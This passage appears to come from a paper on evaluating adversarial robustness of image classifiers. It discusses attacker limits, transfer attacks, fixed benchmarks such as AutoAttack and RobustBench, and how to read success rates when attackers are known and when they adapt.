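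A limited attacker can still mount a strong attack, so the evaluator should limit what the attacker may know and the resources it may use, then look for the strongest attack within those limits. NES and NATTACK had the same access and query limit, but left random self-ensemble at 79.7% and 48.6%. Only the lower figure is a reasonable estimate of what an attacker with those resources can do. Zhang and colleagues' attackers had no access to a defence's parameters and could try at most ten rounds on each page, yet still succeeded more than 90% of the time on average. They did know how each defence worked, which an ordinary attacker may not.

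An evaluator can make this mistake with transferred attacks too. Dong and colleagues tested two CIFAR-10 networks on BIM examples made with TRADES, a robust classifier. The undefended network kept 70.3% accuracy and the one trained with PGD kept 70.2%. Croce and colleagues later found that examples from robust networks transfer poorly to ordinary ones, while examples from one ordinary network transfer well to another. An attacker with the same limited access could have used an ordinary network as the substitute, and would probably have lowered the undefended network's accuracy much more. The similar scores therefore do not show that adversarial training is pointless against an attacker who cannot query the classifier.

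The other argument for a fixed attack is that it makes results comparable, which is also one reason AutoAttack's settings are fixed. If experts design a new attack for every defence, a five-point difference between two defences may reflect how much time they spent on each. This argument is strongest for similar classifiers and weak for a defence with an unusual design, because the attack may fail only on that defence. RobustBench's exclusions and its column for external results are meant to limit this risk while keeping the benefits of a fixed attack.

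A weaker attack can be enough to reject a classifier, just as a small query limit can, but it is not enough to accept one. In Dong and colleagues' tests, FGSM reduced the accuracy of a classifier called DeepDefense to 9.2% at 8/255, so FGSM alone would have shown that it failed a 50% requirement. TRADES would have met a 60% requirement under FGSM but failed it under BIM.

A fixed set of known attacks also works as a regression test. If a filter blocked 98% of the set last month and blocks 80% after an update, the update weakened the filter against those attacks. The operator can learn this in minutes without knowing the filter's true robust accuracy. An unchanged score would not show that the update was safe against new attacks.

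Finally, a weaker attack can be used to estimate expected losses if the operator knows what attackers do. Suppose 95% of attempts against a system copy known attacks, which succeed 2% of the time, and the other 5% adapt to the defence and succeed 96% of the time. The overall success rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 96% = 6.7%, much closer to 2% than to 96%. But about 72% of the successful attempts are adaptive. If the share of adaptive attempts grew from 5% to 10%, the overall rate would rise to 11.4%, even if neither the defence nor the attacks changed.
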